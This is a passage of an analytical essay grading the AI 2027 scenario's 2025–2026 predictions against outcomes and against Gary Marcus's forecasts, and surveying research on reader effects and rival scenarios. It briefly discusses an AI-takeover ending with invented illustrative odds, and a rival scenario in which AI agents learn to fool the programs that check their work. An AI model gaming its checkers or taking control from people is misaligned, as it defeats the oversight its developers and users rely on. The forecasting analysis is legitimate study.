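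At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months and end in late 2027. The 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the supply of computing power and researchers to grow more slowly, so their adjusted range for this part of the story was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. The average of the individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly preferred the category average, the least flattering of the three, so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result.

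In August 2026 the team estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast. They had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 coding score, which had been one of the worst misses, so part of the improvement may come from that change. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but not the next one, "China Wakes Up". In that chapter China's leaders gradually merge the country's AI projects and build a vast new computing centre, and the team had seen no sign of this. They had also expected the public to become much more concerned about AI than their chosen survey showed.

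### Marcus's predictions for 2025

Marcus's predictions should be checked the same way. He doubted that any AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and he was largely right. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was helping a lot with coding but much less with the rest of AI research. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten difficult tasks in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this prediction as correct.

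He was less accurate about how long useful agents would take. He thought that systems like Agent-1 would probably remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years. Within about four months, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, which suggests it was already more than a demonstration. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, though this is probably an overestimate.

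On this evidence, Marcus was more accurate about the end of 2025, and AI 2027 was more accurate about what came soon after. Neither result is very precise. Marcus gave few dates and used vague words such as "reliable" and "truly", and the AI 2027 team wrote its own predictions, chose the measures and graded the results. An independent grader could choose the predictions and the averaging method before looking at any outcomes.

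### What good marks say about the ending

AI 2027 made its predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending existing trends, and its team warned from the start that everything after 2026 was much less certain. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post pointed out that people can grade the scenario's claims about AI's capabilities but not yet those about AI's goals.

Good marks can still tell us something. Suppose a reader starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and then sees two years of results that are four times as likely if AI is progressing fast as they are if it is progressing slowly:

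| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 27% |
| Fast progress, people keep control | 30% | 55% |
| Fast progress, AI takes over | 10% | 18% |

In these invented figures, the chance of a takeover nearly doubles because slow progress has become less likely. But the share of fast-progress worlds that end in takeover stays at a quarter. The results so far can't show which of the story's two endings is more likely, since both contain the same events until late 2027.

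When a forecaster expects human-level AI is only loosely connected to the benchmark scores they predict in the short term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. It adds that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time without predicting low scores, if they think the benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

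### What the story does to its readers

Lifland told Filan that one reason to write a scenario is that it feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. The laboratory experiments on imagination suggest that a scenario may also make the events it describes seem more likely. Marcus worried instead that frightening stories help AI companies raise money and encourage governments to race. None of these sources measured AI 2027's effect on its readers' beliefs.

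The closest experiments seem to be those Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people news headlines about AI. Some headlines described catastrophic risks, others present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about present harms. Across the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about existential risk.

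This is good evidence that even a short text can change how worried people are, and it counts against the common claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. But a long story with characters and dates may affect people differently from a headline, and greater concern doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability estimate. Someone could become more worried because they had started to take an old estimate seriously, which Günther Anders would have considered an improvement.

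A researcher could test how AI 2027 affects readers' forecasts by giving some people the catastrophic ending, some the hopeful one, and some both in a random order. Another group could read a plain summary of the same events, which would separate the effect of the information from that of Alexander's prose. Before reading, just afterwards and a month later, everyone would estimate the chance of an AI takeover by a fixed date. They would also estimate the chance of the exact story happening, to show whether they were confusing it with the broader outcome.

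### Rival scenarios

The team offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario and asked critics to start from wherever they thought the story first went wrong. David Abecassis, one of the early reviewers, wrote an alternative branch. Another critic, who thought the whole scenario was far off, posted a list of predictions instead of a story, titled *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). Two of the predictions are that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027 and that nothing particularly scary will have happened by then. Nobody can grade the first without a definition of "meaningfully".

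The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* covers a much wider range of futures. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one organisation or many control the most advanced systems. Each has two possible endings, making ten. In "The Plateau", developers run short of useful data, and agents learn to fool the programs that check their work instead of mastering their tasks. Marcus found this kind of future missing from AI 2027. The centre consulted outside experts and also talked to the AI 2027 team, so the two sets of scenarios aren't fully independent.

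Other scenarios keep the fast progress and change what follows. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) begins 2027 with a four-way race, so several superhuman AIs have to deal with one another as well as with people. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape it. Their team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a proposal, not a prediction. It depicts the kind of long slowdown that the team had struggled to write for AI 2027.
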